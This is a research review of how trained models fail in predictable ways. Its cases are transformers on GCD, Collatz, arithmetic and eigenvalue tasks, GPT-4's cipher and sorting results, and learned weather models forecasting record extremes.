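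Three rules describe almost all of the model's answers:

1. Pairs with the same GCD get the same answer.
2. The GCDs that the model gets right are products of the primes that divide the base.
3. For any other GCD, the model answers with the largest number from its correct set that divides the true GCD.

In base 10 the relevant primes are 2 and 5, and the set of GCDs up to 100 that the model predicts correctly is 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. If the true GCD is 15, the model answers 5, the largest number in this set that divides 15. If the true GCD is 36, it answers 4 for the same reason. In Charton's test, the model gave these two wrong answers essentially every time.

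The last digits of a number explain the pattern. In base 10, the last digit shows whether 2 or 5 divides the number, and the last two digits show whether 4 or 25 does. Divisibility by 3 depends on all the digits. A model that had learned only to compare last digits would give exactly these answers. Because 31 is prime, the last digits in base 31 show only whether 31 divides the number, and the model gets only the GCDs 1 and 31 right.

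The rules also imply an overall accuracy. Two random numbers have a GCD of k with probability 6/(π²k²), so summing this over every k in the model's correct set gives the share of random pairs it should get right.

| Base | Accuracy implied by the rules | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.1% | 81.6% |
| 10 | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| 15 | 71.2% | 71.7% |
| 30 | 94.6% | 94.7% |
| 31 | 60.9% | 61.3% |

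The measured figures are from the best of six runs, which may be why they are all slightly higher. The paper's formula for bases with several prime factors combines those factors incorrectly, so Charton's own theoretical figures fit much less well (88.6% for base 10 and 80.3% for base 15) and make the rules look less accurate than they are.

Model size made little difference. In base 30, a one-layer model with under 300,000 parameters reached 93.3%, and a 24-layer model with 714 million reached 93.4%. If the errors came from too little capacity, the larger model should have made far fewer. Recurrent networks, an older design, gave similar results when trained on the same kind of data.

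### How the correct set grows

If a model learns a procedure in pieces, its accuracy should rise in jumps, and Charton found that it does. Early in training, the base-30 model correctly predicted 17 of the GCDs up to 100, each the product of one number from {1, 2, 4}, one from {1, 3, 9} and one from {1, 5}. Around epoch 50 (an epoch is 300,000 examples), it learned 25, and with it 50, 75 and 100. It added 8, 24, 40 and 72 around epoch 220, and 27 and 54 around epoch 660. The rules held throughout, so the predicted errors changed as the model learned more GCDs. For a pair with a GCD of 50, the model would answer 10 before it learned 25, and 50 afterwards.

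With large bases, models sometimes learn small primes that do not divide the base, but only after a long delay. The base-1000 model could correctly predict 13 GCDs by epoch 84, and then its training loss stayed flat for about a hundred epochs. Between epochs 188 and 193, its accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 rose from 0.2% to 93%. By epoch 220 it could correctly predict 22 GCDs, and for pairs with a GCD of 36 it answered 12 instead of the 4 that the earlier rules implied. Charton compares this to *grokking*, in which a model suddenly starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. The comparison is loose, because these models trained on fresh examples throughout rather than on a fixed set they could memorise.

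Charton therefore had to widen the second rule to include small primes, but left the first and third unchanged. An evaluator can use the rules to predict a model's errors from what it currently gets right, but not to predict when it will learn the next prime and stop making those errors. The base-625 model learned the divisors of its base within 5 epochs but did not learn to handle 2 until epoch 634.

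The rules also held for much better models. When Charton included more small numbers in the training pairs, the best models correctly predicted 73 of the first 100 GCDs. They still output 1 for every prime GCD from 29 to 97. For GCDs of 49 and 98, they output 7 and 14.

### When the wrong answer stops being predictable

In all of those experiments, small GCDs were much more common in training than large ones. Charton also trained a base-10 model on equal numbers of examples for each GCD from 1 to 100. Its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% at epoch 266 to 6% at epoch 267 and 4% at epoch 268.

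The model still sorted the pairs into the same groups. It treated all pairs with a GCD of 1, 3, 7, 9, 11 and so on alike, but its answer for that group kept changing, from 1 at epoch 266 to either 11 or 19 at epoch 267 and 73 at epoch 268. In ordinary training, 1 is the best single answer for this group because it is by far the most common GCD. When all GCDs are equally common, no answer from the group is better than any other, so the model's answer drifts. A tester could still predict which pairs the model would confuse and that its answer would come from the right group, but not the exact answer.

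In base 1000 even that weaker pattern faded, which shows that a model can become less predictable as it becomes more capable. By epoch 400 the model gave 18 different answers to pairs with a GCD of 1, none more than 13% of the time. It kept improving, and by epoch 740 it could handle 95 of the 100 GCDs, although it was right on only 43% of the pairs with a GCD of 1.

The first rule also carries over imperfectly to other problems. In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) trained models to find the remainder when aᵇ is divided by c. One partly trained model answered 19 for all 10,012 test problems whose correct answer was 91, which looks like the GCD result. But the test contained only 512 different problems. When Africa and colleagues removed the duplicates and tested more problems, the most common answer became 1, and the model answered 19 only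 on common inputs. Learning in pieces carried over better. Between epochs 1725 and 1750, accuracy jumped from 20% to 100% for the divisors 23, 46, 69 and 92 together, all multiples of 23. In this task, it was easier to predict where the model would fail than what it would answer.

### The long Collatz step

A GCD model chooses from a small set of answers. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025) studies a function with millions of possible answers, based on the Collatz sequence. In that sequence, the number after n is n/2 if n is even and (3n + 1)/2 if n is odd.

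The *long Collatz step* combines several of these moves. Start with an odd number n and apply (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even. Call the number of applications k. Then halve until the result is odd, and call the number of halvings k′. The answer is

[(3/2)ᵏ(n + 1) − 1] / 2^k′.

For n = 13, one application gives 20, so k = 1. Halving gives 10 and then 5, so k′ = 2 and the answer is 5. A model that halved only once would answer 10, which is the error the analysis below implies for the base-11 model. The number 13 is only an illustration, since the models were trained on random odd numbers up to a trillion and almost never saw numbers this small.

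Charton and Narayanan trained one model for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million examples each. Accuracy was 99.7% in bases 24 and 32 but 25% in base 3. The scores clustered around a few levels, and during training each model jumped from one of these levels to the next. Models in different bases also failed on the same inputs. The base-15 and base-17 models were both right or both wrong on 98% of 100,000 test numbers.

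The levels come from the binary form of n. The first loop length, k, is the number of ones at the end. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary, so k = 1. The second loop length, k′, can be worked out for k = 1 by writing n = 4m + 1. The first operation gives 6m + 2, and one halving gives 3m + 1. If m is even, this is odd and the halving stops, so k′ = 1 and n ends in 001. If m is odd, write it as 2p + 1. A second halving then gives 3p + 2, which is odd if p is odd. In that case k′ = 2 and n ends in 1101, as 13 does. Charton and Narayanan prove that the last k + k′ + 1 binary digits determine both loop lengths. They also show that each pair of lengths occurs for a fraction 1/2^(k+k′) of odd numbers.

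If a model can use only the last binary digit, it cannot tell odd numbers apart. It treats them all as the most common case, k = k′ = 1, and is right 25% of the time. With a second digit, it can separate numbers ending in 01 from those ending in 11 and treat the second group as k = 2 and k′ = 1, which raises accuracy to 37.5%. A third digit raises it to 56.25% and a fourth to 71.875%.

This also explains why the base matters so much. In base 32, each digit stands for exactly five binary digits, so the binary ending is easy to read. In an odd base, that ending depends on all the digits.

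### Answers from the wrong loop lengths

The correct answer to a long Collatz step is always odd. A model that guessed at random would give an even answer half the time, but in base 27, 88% of the errors were even. Charton and Narayanan found that, in odd bases, about 70% of the wrong answers were exactly 2, 4, 8 or another small power of two times the correct answer, as they would be if the model stopped halving too early.

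Each model can handle values of k up to some maximum, and for each of those values it can handle k′ up to some maximum. When k is within range but k′ is too large, the model uses the largest k′ it has learned. The base-27 model, for example, could handle up to three halvings when k = 1, two when k = 2, and one when k = 3 or 4. On inputs that needed more halvings, 99% of the model's answers were too large by a power of two.

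If this account is right, the number of binary digits a model can use should alone determine both its accuracy and the share of its answers that are too large by a power of two. The base-11 model can use two digits, so it handles k = 1 and k = 2, which cover 75% of inputs. It should be right on the half of these that need one halving and too large by a power of two on the other half. The same calculation works for the other levels.

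| Binary digits used | Loop lengths (k, k′) handled | Base | Correct: implied | Correct: measured | Too large by a power of two: implied | Too large by a power of two: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1) | 3 | 25.0% | 24.8% | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| 2 | also (2,1) | 11 | 37.5% | 37.3% | 37.5% | 37.2% |
| 3 | also (1,2), (3,1) | 19 | 56.3% | 55.9% | 31.3% | 30.9% |
| 4 | also (1,3), (2,2), (4,1) | 27 | 71.9% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 21.6% |
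| 5 | also (1,4), (2,3), (3,2), (5,1) | 9 | 82.8% | 82.6% | 14.1% | 13.8% |

The fit is very close, which means a user could correct many of the errors without knowing the right answers. Because the right answer is always odd, halving any even answer until it becomes odd would raise the base-27 model's accuracy from 71.4% to about 93%.

The pattern is less exact in even bases. The last digit shows whether a number is odd, and every answer in the training data was odd, so these models nearly always end their answers with an odd digit. When they halve too few times, they give an odd number very close to 2, 4 or 8 times the correct answer. In base 26, only 328 of 10,675 errors were exact multiples of this kind. Charton and Narayanan still attribute about 80% of the errors in bases 22, 26 and 38 to too few halvings, counting near multiples and answers that also lost a digit or two at the end.

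The remaining errors, which the paper calls hard errors, occur when k is too large for the model. The model then usually answers as if k were the largest value it has learned and k′ were 1. These answers can only be approximate, because the formula never gives a whole number with those values. For example, when n = 7, the true k is 3, but the formula with the base-11 model's values gives 8.5. This pattern accounts for 82% of the hard errors in base 26 and 92% in base 27.

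According to the paper's abstract, wrong loop lengths account for over 90% of failures, and its discussion puts the average share of errors explained at 97%. The paper does not show the full count behind either figure, but its partial results support both. The two kinds of error together account for about 98% of the failures in base 27 and 92% in base 26. The base 26 figure is more generous because it allows for rounding and missing digits.

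This account works least well for the most accurate models. The base-24 model made only 243 errors on 100,000 numbers, and most of its wrong answers were within 3% of the correct one. A wrong loop length would make the answer wrong by a factor of 2 or 1.5, so these models must have got the overall calculation right. Their wrong answers typically had the correct first and last digits and mistakes in the middle, and models in different bases gave different wrong answers to the same input. The arithmetic seems to be the hard part for these models, although Charton and Narayanan conclude that the hard part of the task is the loops rather than the arithmetic. The inputs that caused errors were still predictable, since the base-32 model failed on every input with k above 9.

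The rarity of long loops in training does not seem to be the only reason the models fail on them. When Charton and Narayanan trained models on many more numbers with large k, most even-base models gained little or got worse, and the accuracy of the odd-base models fell to almost zero. The rules describe the models' answers very well but do not explain how the models compute them. In particular, it is not known how an odd-base model works out a binary ending. Conversion to binary seems unlikely, because only 8 of 108 models trained to convert numbers between bases reached 98% accuracy, and all 8 worked between closely related bases such as 4 and 8.

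### Which digits a model learns first

Partly learned procedures also produce recognisable errors in ordinary arithmetic. People add from right to left because carries move left. *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers below 1,000. The models learned the digits in the opposite order, from thousands to units, even when they had to write the units digit first. A half-trained model therefore gets the rough size of the sum right and the last digits wrong, much as the diagonalisation model kept its eigenvalues right. The order was the same in a model ten times larger and in a pretrained language model with a billion parameters.

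Their explanation is that a model first learns what it can predict about the answer from a single input digit. A large hundreds digit in one of the numbers makes a large thousands digit in the sum more likely. A single units digit doesn't help predict the units digit of the sum, because the units digits of the other three numbers are random. The model can use the hundreds digits to predict the hundreds digit of the sum only once it can account for the carry into the thousands, and the same applies to the lower digits.

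To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit of every training answer with a random one. Even after very long training, the model's error rate on most of the lower digits stayed near 90%, the rate for guessing. Random labels might have disrupted training, so they also kept the correct answers and gave the model no training signal for the thousands digit. The model still failed to learn the other digits. This is good evidence that the later pieces of the procedure depend on the earlier ones.

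But models do not always learn the digits in this order. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports that models adding two five-digit numbers learn the higher digits more slowly. Zhao and colleagues' explanation does not obviously depend on how many numbers the model adds, so it does not account for the difference. One possible reason is that a column of two digits has only 100 combinations, which a model can memorise, whereas a column of four has 10,000.

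In multiplication, models learn the digits in a third order. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to multiply a long number by a single digit, the models learned the units digit early and the other digits starting from the leading ones. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found a similar pattern for products of two four-digit numbers, where the model learned the outermost digits first and the middle ones last. By the paper's count, each outermost digit depends directly on one pair of input digits, and each middle digit on four pairs. When the digits had no spaces between them, the model never learned the middle ones. A model that gets half of such products right may therefore have mastered most digit positions and still be failing on one or two.

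These results predict which digits will be wrong but not what the model will write in their place. Zhao and colleagues' sorting experiments come closer to predicting the answer. Their model had to put four numbers in order, and it sometimes combined digits from two of them to produce numbers that were not in the input. For example, it could turn 6589 and 6682 into 6582 and 6689. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model learned to compare all the digit positions at once, without learning that the leading digits take priority. These errors appeared in 6.6% of tests in which the hundreds and units digits implied opposite orders, and in 3.6% of tests in which they implied the same order.

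### A shortcut for carries in language models

Language models can also seem to use only part of a procedure. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) tested three small and now dated models, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, on addition without written working. These models write the leading digit first, so they have to account for any carry before writing the digits that produce it. Baeumel and colleagues propose that the models predict the carry using only the next column to the right.

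Looking one column ahead is enough for 147 + 293. The middle digits add up to 13, so they produce a carry and the answer starts with 4. For 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9, and whether they produce a carry depends on the units. A model that looks only one column ahead can't determine this, and may start its answer with 3 instead of 4. The hypothesis predicts which sums will go wrong and that the first digit will be off by one.

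Baeumel and colleagues calculate that this shortcut would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time when adding two numbers, and they point to Gemma's 97.1% as a near-perfect match. But they treat the 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. Of the 100 possible digit pairs, 10 add up to 9, so the expected accuracy with random digits is 95%. That is close to Mistral's 94.6% but clearly below Gemma's score, so Gemma may sometimes look further ahead.

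A second test supports this view better. Baeumel and colleagues wrote five sets of 100 sums, each set with a different pattern of carries. Mistral and Gemma did well on the first digit in the three sets where looking one column ahead is enough. They did poorly in the two sets where the middle digits add up to 9, even though one of those sets has no carries. If carries alone caused the errors, the models would have done well on that set.

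### Did the rules come before the errors?

An explanation is less convincing when it is fitted to errors that have already occurred, as the GCD and Collatz rules both were at first. Charton inferred the GCD rules from tables of the models' answers. Charton and Narayanan report that they formed their hypothesis from the ratios between wrong and correct answers, then checked it on test examples. The rules became convincing because they later worked for many bases, and because one simple account fits so many separate numbers.

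Someone who knew no number theory could have predicted many of the GCD errors from a table of the model's past answers, because the model gives one answer per GCD. Predicting the answer for a new GCD or a new base requires number theory. A table would be useless for the Collatz models, because the first 50 million odd numbers have 23.5 million different answers. An automated search for groups with high error could have found the failing inputs if it had the last few binary digits as a feature, but few people would think to include binary digits for a model that reads base 27. Even Charton and Narayanan did not start with the full theory. Their experiments suggested the link between the binary ending and k′, which they describe as non-obvious, and they then proved it.

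Knowing the theory can also mislead researchers. Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying number theory with deep learning*, trained transformers to decide whether a number is squarefree, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it. The input was the number's remainders on division by the first 100 primes, a format chosen to hide divisibility by squares. The best model was right 70.6% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering yes. Five follow-up experiments gave no support for the natural guess that the model had learned to reconstruct the number from its remainders, as a classical theorem allows.

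Lowry-Duda found the explanation by training a model on only the remainders after division by 2 and 3, which still reached 70.1% accuracy. About 81% of odd numbers are squarefree, but only 41% of even ones are, so answering yes for odd numbers and no for even ones is right 70.3% of the time. This rule fails on 9, which is odd but divisible by a square, and on 10, which is even but squarefree. The model was only predicting the function from a correlation, while other mathematicians had kept suggesting ways to compute it. So the procedure a model learns need not be part of any procedure a person would use.

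Similar accuracy does not show that two procedures fail on the same instances, either. The odd-even rule would recognise about 76% of the numbers that are not squarefree and 67% of those that are. Lowry-Duda reports that the full model recognises 59% and 78%, respectively. The model evidently uses related information but classifies numbers as squarefree more often. The evidence for the GCD rules is stronger, because they match the model's individual answers as well as its overall accuracy.

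*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) provides the best evidence that theory can come first. The task was to compute one Collatz step, which is n/2 for even n and 3n + 1 for odd n. When a number is multiplied by 3 in base 6, the carry out of each digit depends only on that digit. A 2 becomes 6, 7 or 8, depending on the incoming carry, and always passes on 1. In base 8, the outgoing carry can also depend on the incoming one. A 5 becomes 15, 16 or 17 and passes on either 1 or 2, so a row of such digits can transmit a change from one end of the number to the other. Before training, Gomezjurado Gonzalez wrote down three comparisons between bases to test whether carries or input length would determine how much data a model needs.

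All three supported the explanation based on carries. The base-6 model needed about 410 different training numbers to reach 90% accuracy and the base-8 model about 6,200, even though numbers are shorter in base 8. The theory also implied that replacing 3n + 1 with 5n + 1 would make base 10 easy and base 6 hard. When Gomezjurado Gonzalez made this change, the base-10 model needed fewer than 500 training numbers and the base-6 model about 10,000.

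These advance predictions concerned the amount of training data, not particular errors. In a later, unplanned analysis, Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that models trained on slightly too little data in bases 8 and 16 failed more often on numbers with long runs of carry-sensitive digits, as the theory would suggest. The theory does not explain why bases 12 and 24 needed four to five times as many training numbers as base 6, although carries are equally simple in all three.

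## The view that failures follow what training made familiar

The same matrix can be easy for one trained model and impossible for another of the same design. The mathematics of the problem is identical in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. One explanation is familiarity. On this view, a model succeeds where similar problems or answers were common in its training data and fails where they were rare, however hard the problem is in itself. Familiarity is harder to measure than a condition number because it depends on the training data as well as the instance. But with small models, researchers choose the training data, so they can vary it while keeping the test problems fixed.

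### Eigenvalues from seven distributions

Charton ran this kind of test on the eigenvalues of symmetric five-by-five matrices. When a program fills a symmetric matrix with independent random numbers, the eigenvalues roughly follow the *semicircle law*, so they lie on both sides of zero and rarely exceed a certain size. To produce other eigenvalues, the program factors the matrix as M = HΛHᵀ, where Λ holds the eigenvalues and the columns of H are the eigenvectors. It replaces the eigenvalues with numbers from another distribution and multiplies the factors back together. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has eigenvalues 3 and −1. Changing the −1 to 1 and keeping the eigenvectors gives the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2).

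Charton compared seven distributions of eigenvalues. The semicircle, uniform, Gaussian and Laplace distributions are symmetric around zero, and the Laplace produces very large values most often. The other three contain only positive eigenvalues. Two are made by taking absolute values of the semicircle and Laplace eigenvalues, and the third, Marchenko–Pastur, comes from multiplying a random matrix by its transpose. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a column for each training distribution and a row for each test distribution.

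| Tested on | Trained on semicircle | Trained on uniform | Trained on Gaussian | Trained on Laplace | Trained on positive semicircle | Trained on positive Laplace | Trained on Marchenko–Pastur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semicircle | 100 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | 34 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gaussian | 36 | 76 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Laplace | 39 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
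| Positive semicircle | 1 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Positive Laplace | 5 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 78 | 100 | 76 |
| Marchenko–Pastur | 0 | 2 | 99 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 100 |

The semicircle-trained model was perfect on its own distribution, scored 34 to 39% on the other symmetric distributions and almost always failed on positive matrices. Models trained on positive matrices scored 100%, so these matrices are not harder in themselves. The eigenvalues of symmetric matrices are not sensitive to small errors, so such sensitivity doesn't explain the failures either.

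An earlier experiment by Charton supports the same point more simply, because the test matrices differed from the training matrices only in scale. Multiplying a matrix by 1.3 multiplies its eigenvalues by 1.3 and leaves its condition number unchanged. Yet accuracy was at least 96% for matrices between 0.6 and 1 times the training scale, 26% at 1.1 times and 2% at 1.3 times. Training on matrices of many scales raised accuracy to 97% or more at every scale in the final comparison, but the model still got no positive matrices right.

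A tester who knew the training distribution could spot many of these unfamiliar matrices without running the model, by adding up each matrix's diagonal entries to get the sum of its eigenvalues. This sum averages 0 for the semicircle matrices, with a standard deviation of about 13, and about 55 for the positive semicircle matrices.

### Rare in training, but easy

In the simplest form of the familiarity view, accuracy on a kind of problem depends on how many examples of that kind the model was trained on. Laplace-trained models are a counterexample. Each of their training eigenvalues was as likely to be negative as positive, so all five were positive in only about one matrix in 32. The share is 0.4% for eight-by-eight matrices and 0.1% for ten-by-ten matrices. The models still scored 100% at both sizes on two of the positive distributions. On Marchenko–Pastur matrices, they scored 97% at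 eight-by-eight and 74% at ten-by-ten.

The amount of training needed is also evidence against the simple version. A model trained only on positive semicircle matrices needed 4.5 million examples to reach 99% accuracy on them. The Laplace-trained model needed 2.4 million, of which only about 75,000 would have been positive. For eight-by-eight matrices, the model trained on the semicircle distribution was still near 0% accuracy on that distribution after 36 million examples, while the Laplace-trained model reached 99% on it after 13.2 million.

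Charton concludes that transformers do not merely interpolate between memorised examples. The results rule out looking up whole matrices, but they are consistent with the view that failures follow what training made familiar, if familiarity depends more on the variety of examples than on their frequency. The uniform training set draws eigenvalues independently, which produces every combination of positive and negative values. The semicircle set uses ordinary random matrices, whose eigenvalues tend to spread out on both sides of zero and are almost never all positive. That would explain why the uniform-trained model scored 92% on positive semicircle matrices and the semicircle-trained model 1%, although the eigenvalues cover a similar range in both training sets.

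The range of eigenvalues in the training data matters too. The average eigenvalue of a five-by-five Marchenko–Pastur matrix is about 29, and the uniform distribution stops at about 22 if it has the same spread as the semicircle. The uniform-trained model got 2% of those matrices right. As matrices grow, Marchenko–Pastur eigenvalues move further beyond the usual range of the other distributions, which is probably why the accuracy of the Gaussian-trained models fell from 99% on five-by-five matrices to 41% on eight-by-eight and 3% on ten-by-ten. The choice of training data also affected models for other problems, including GCD and the inversion of symmetric matrices.

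### Probable and improbable text

Language models learn mostly from text that nobody arranged for an experiment, so researchers testing the effect of familiarity have to find tasks that are equally complex but differ in how often people write about them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression*. They reasoned that models trained mainly to predict the next word of internet text should do worse on rare tasks than on common ones, worse when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text, and somewhat worse when the input is improbable.

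The second prediction is surprising for tasks that have only one right answer. The argument for it uses Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output).

When a model decodes a cipher, only one message fits the coded text, so the first factor should determine the answer. But if the model estimates that factor imprecisely, several messages remain possible, and the second factor favours the most ordinary one, much as it would for a person guessing at a half-decoded message.

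McCoy and colleagues used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People use a shift of 13 online to hide spoilers, a shift of 3 is famous because Julius Caesar used it, and a shift of 1 is the obvious textbook example. The other 22 shifts are rare. To vary the probability of the text, they took 100 sentences from a news site, swapped some words for unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words to make a third, even less probable set. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on some of the matched pairs.

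| What differs | More familiar version | Accuracy | Less familiar version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decode a shift of 3 | 76% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Task | Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Task | Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Task | Compute (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | Compute (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Output | Decode a shift of 13 into a probable sentence | 51% | Decode it into an improbable one | 13% |
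| Output | Reverse words into a probable sentence | 97% | Reverse them into an improbable one | 53% |
| Input | Encode a probable sentence with a shift of 13 | 21% | Encode an improbable one | 11% |

The formula (9/5)x + 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, which is why it is common.

The cipher results are the most convincing. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on the three common shifts and below 3% on all the others, and difficulty cannot explain why it did worse on a shift of 2 than on shifts of 1 and 3. Sorting provides a useful control. In a large collection of web text, alphabetical order appears about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order appear about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well both ways (82% and 80%). The acronym comparison is less conclusive because first letters might be easier to pick out for reasons other than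 familiarity, although GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of the words in a separate test.

The wrong answers also fit the theory. GPT-4 received a sentence about something that "was not exactly planned from the beginning", encoded with a shift of 12. It answered in fluent English that had almost no connection to the message: "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

These scores are from 2023 and come from simple prompts without written working, so they don't show what current models can do. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that the less familiar version of a task would be harder. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested that claim again on o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. They found that most of the gap between common and rare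 tasks had disappeared. On acronyms, for example, o1-preview scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters.

Near-perfect scores can hide a difference in difficulty, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1-preview again sorted better in alphabetical than in reverse order. It also decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12, except when the answers were highly probable sentences. The model used far more tokens on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, even though its accuracy did not show a gap between them. For three of the five pairs of tasks, however, it used nearly the same number of tokens on both tasks.

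The effect of output probability was more persistent. Accuracy on the cipher task ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model might avoid the effect by running a program to decode the text. An evaluator would need harder versions of the tasks or a measure of effort to detect any effect of familiarity in a model that already answers everything correctly.

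### Weather beyond the record

Many learned weather models train on ERA5, a public reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Anyone can therefore check whether an event exceeds a model's training record. The margin by which it does so is the predictor of failure here. This margin is a solution feature because it depends on the true outcome, so forecasters know it only after the event.

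*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It defines a record as a value more extreme than any at the same location in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave can produce many of them.

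Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi were more accurate than HRES at most *lead times* (how far ahead a forecast is made). For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate than all three learned models at almost every lead time. The learned models forecast too few records and made them too mild. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken, while HRES's errors grew much less. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the forecasts. If a forecast could never rise above an old record of 38°C, it would be 1 degree too low on a day of 39°C and 4 degrees too low on a day of 42°C. They conclude that the learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

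However, a forecast can show the same pattern without any such problem. The three learned models give a single forecast, and training them to minimise squared error makes them predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose 36°C and 42°C are equally likely and the record is 40°C. The best forecast by squared error is 39°C, which is 3 degrees too low if the record is broken and 3 degrees too high if it isn't. Someone who looks only at broken records will see only the forecasts that were too low. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal forecast of the average can fall further short as the selected outcomes become more extreme. Zhang and colleagues knew that selecting by outcome can distort a comparison. They also selected cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, and HRES was still more accurate.

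The choice of reference data is another difficulty. Zhang and colleagues graded the main learned models against ERA5 but graded HRES against ECMWF's own analysis of the weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid, using the same reference for every model. Two days ahead, all three learned models predicted heat and cold records better than HRES when ERA5 was the reference, but worse when the ECMWF analysis was. HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records with either reference, so the evidence that the learned models are weak on records is stronger for wind than for temperature.

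A forecast that is consistently too mild can still be informative, because a user can correct it. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same kind of statistical correction to all four models. After correction, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds.

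### Forecasts that give a range of outcomes

Newer learned models produce an *ensemble*, a set of possible forecasts, instead of one average. *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) quotes a researcher outside the study who called the three models an "older generation". Zhang and Engelke suspected that the newer models would also struggle to extrapolate, according to *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026).

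The first results for heat do not support this view. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two learned ensembles built by others, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the records of 2022. Between 39 and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21% for WeatherGen. On these records, the learned ensembles' mean forecasts were off by 1.4 to 2.9 degrees on average, and the physics-based ensemble's by 2.8 to 4.1 degrees.

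If unfamiliarity were the main cause of failure, the learned models should lose their advantage as events become more extreme. Wessel and colleagues tested this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). In forecasts made three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 23% better than the physics-based ensemble's for temperatures in the top tenth of the historical range and 24% better for record temperatures. WeatherGen's advantage grew from 16% to 21%.

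The physics-based ensemble missed more records partly because its forecasts covered a narrow range. A standard statistical correction reduced its misses to between 9 and 16%, but the corrected ensemble forecast records too often. The learned ensembles' advantage was also smaller against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where they missed 50 to 52% of records and the physics-based ensemble missed 62 to 63%. Wessel and colleagues do not rule out limits on extrapolation, but any such limits did not make the learned forecasts worse than the physics-based ones in this test.

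Van Velthoven and colleagues tested forecasts of heat further beyond the records, measuring the margin in standard deviations of each location's past monthly extremes. They used a score that covers both the probability and the size of an event. Two days ahead, four learned ensembles beat the physics-based one by 18 to 34% at the old heat record and by 55 to 62% at two standard deviations beyond it. The larger advantage is only weak evidence against the familiarity view, because it rests on 28 cases and came mostly from fewer false alarms. The physics-based ensemble forecast these temperatures about eight times as often as they occurred. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse by a related score.

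The results for cold are better evidence of extrapolation, because all four learned ensembles outperformed the physics-based one in two-day forecasts of the 203 most extreme cases. For wind, two of the models lost their advantage at the largest margins and longest lead times, and a small version of a third was worse throughout.

A local record may also be a poor measure of unfamiliarity. These models train on data from the whole globe, so a temperature that has never occurred in London may be familiar to them from Madrid. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, perhaps because it resembled past extremes elsewhere. They also cite an experiment in which another learned model, FourCastNet, forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included them. Removing a type of event from training and then testing on it isolates the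 effect of familiarity better than comparing records with ordinary days, because records may be harder to forecast for other reasons.

### Estimating familiarity without the training data

Outsiders can't see what most large language models were trained on, so they have to estimate familiarity from a *proxy*, usually a public collection of web text. McCoy and colleagues counted phrases in two such collections, C4 and the Pile. In C4 they found 95,942 mentions of alphabetical order and 629 of reverse alphabetical order. That difference is so large that alphabetical order is probably more common in GPT-4's training data too. In the Pile they found four variants of Pig Latin, a word game that adds a syllable to the ends of words. These appeared only 68, 46, 26 and 8 times, so a modest difference between the Pile and the real training data could change their ranking.

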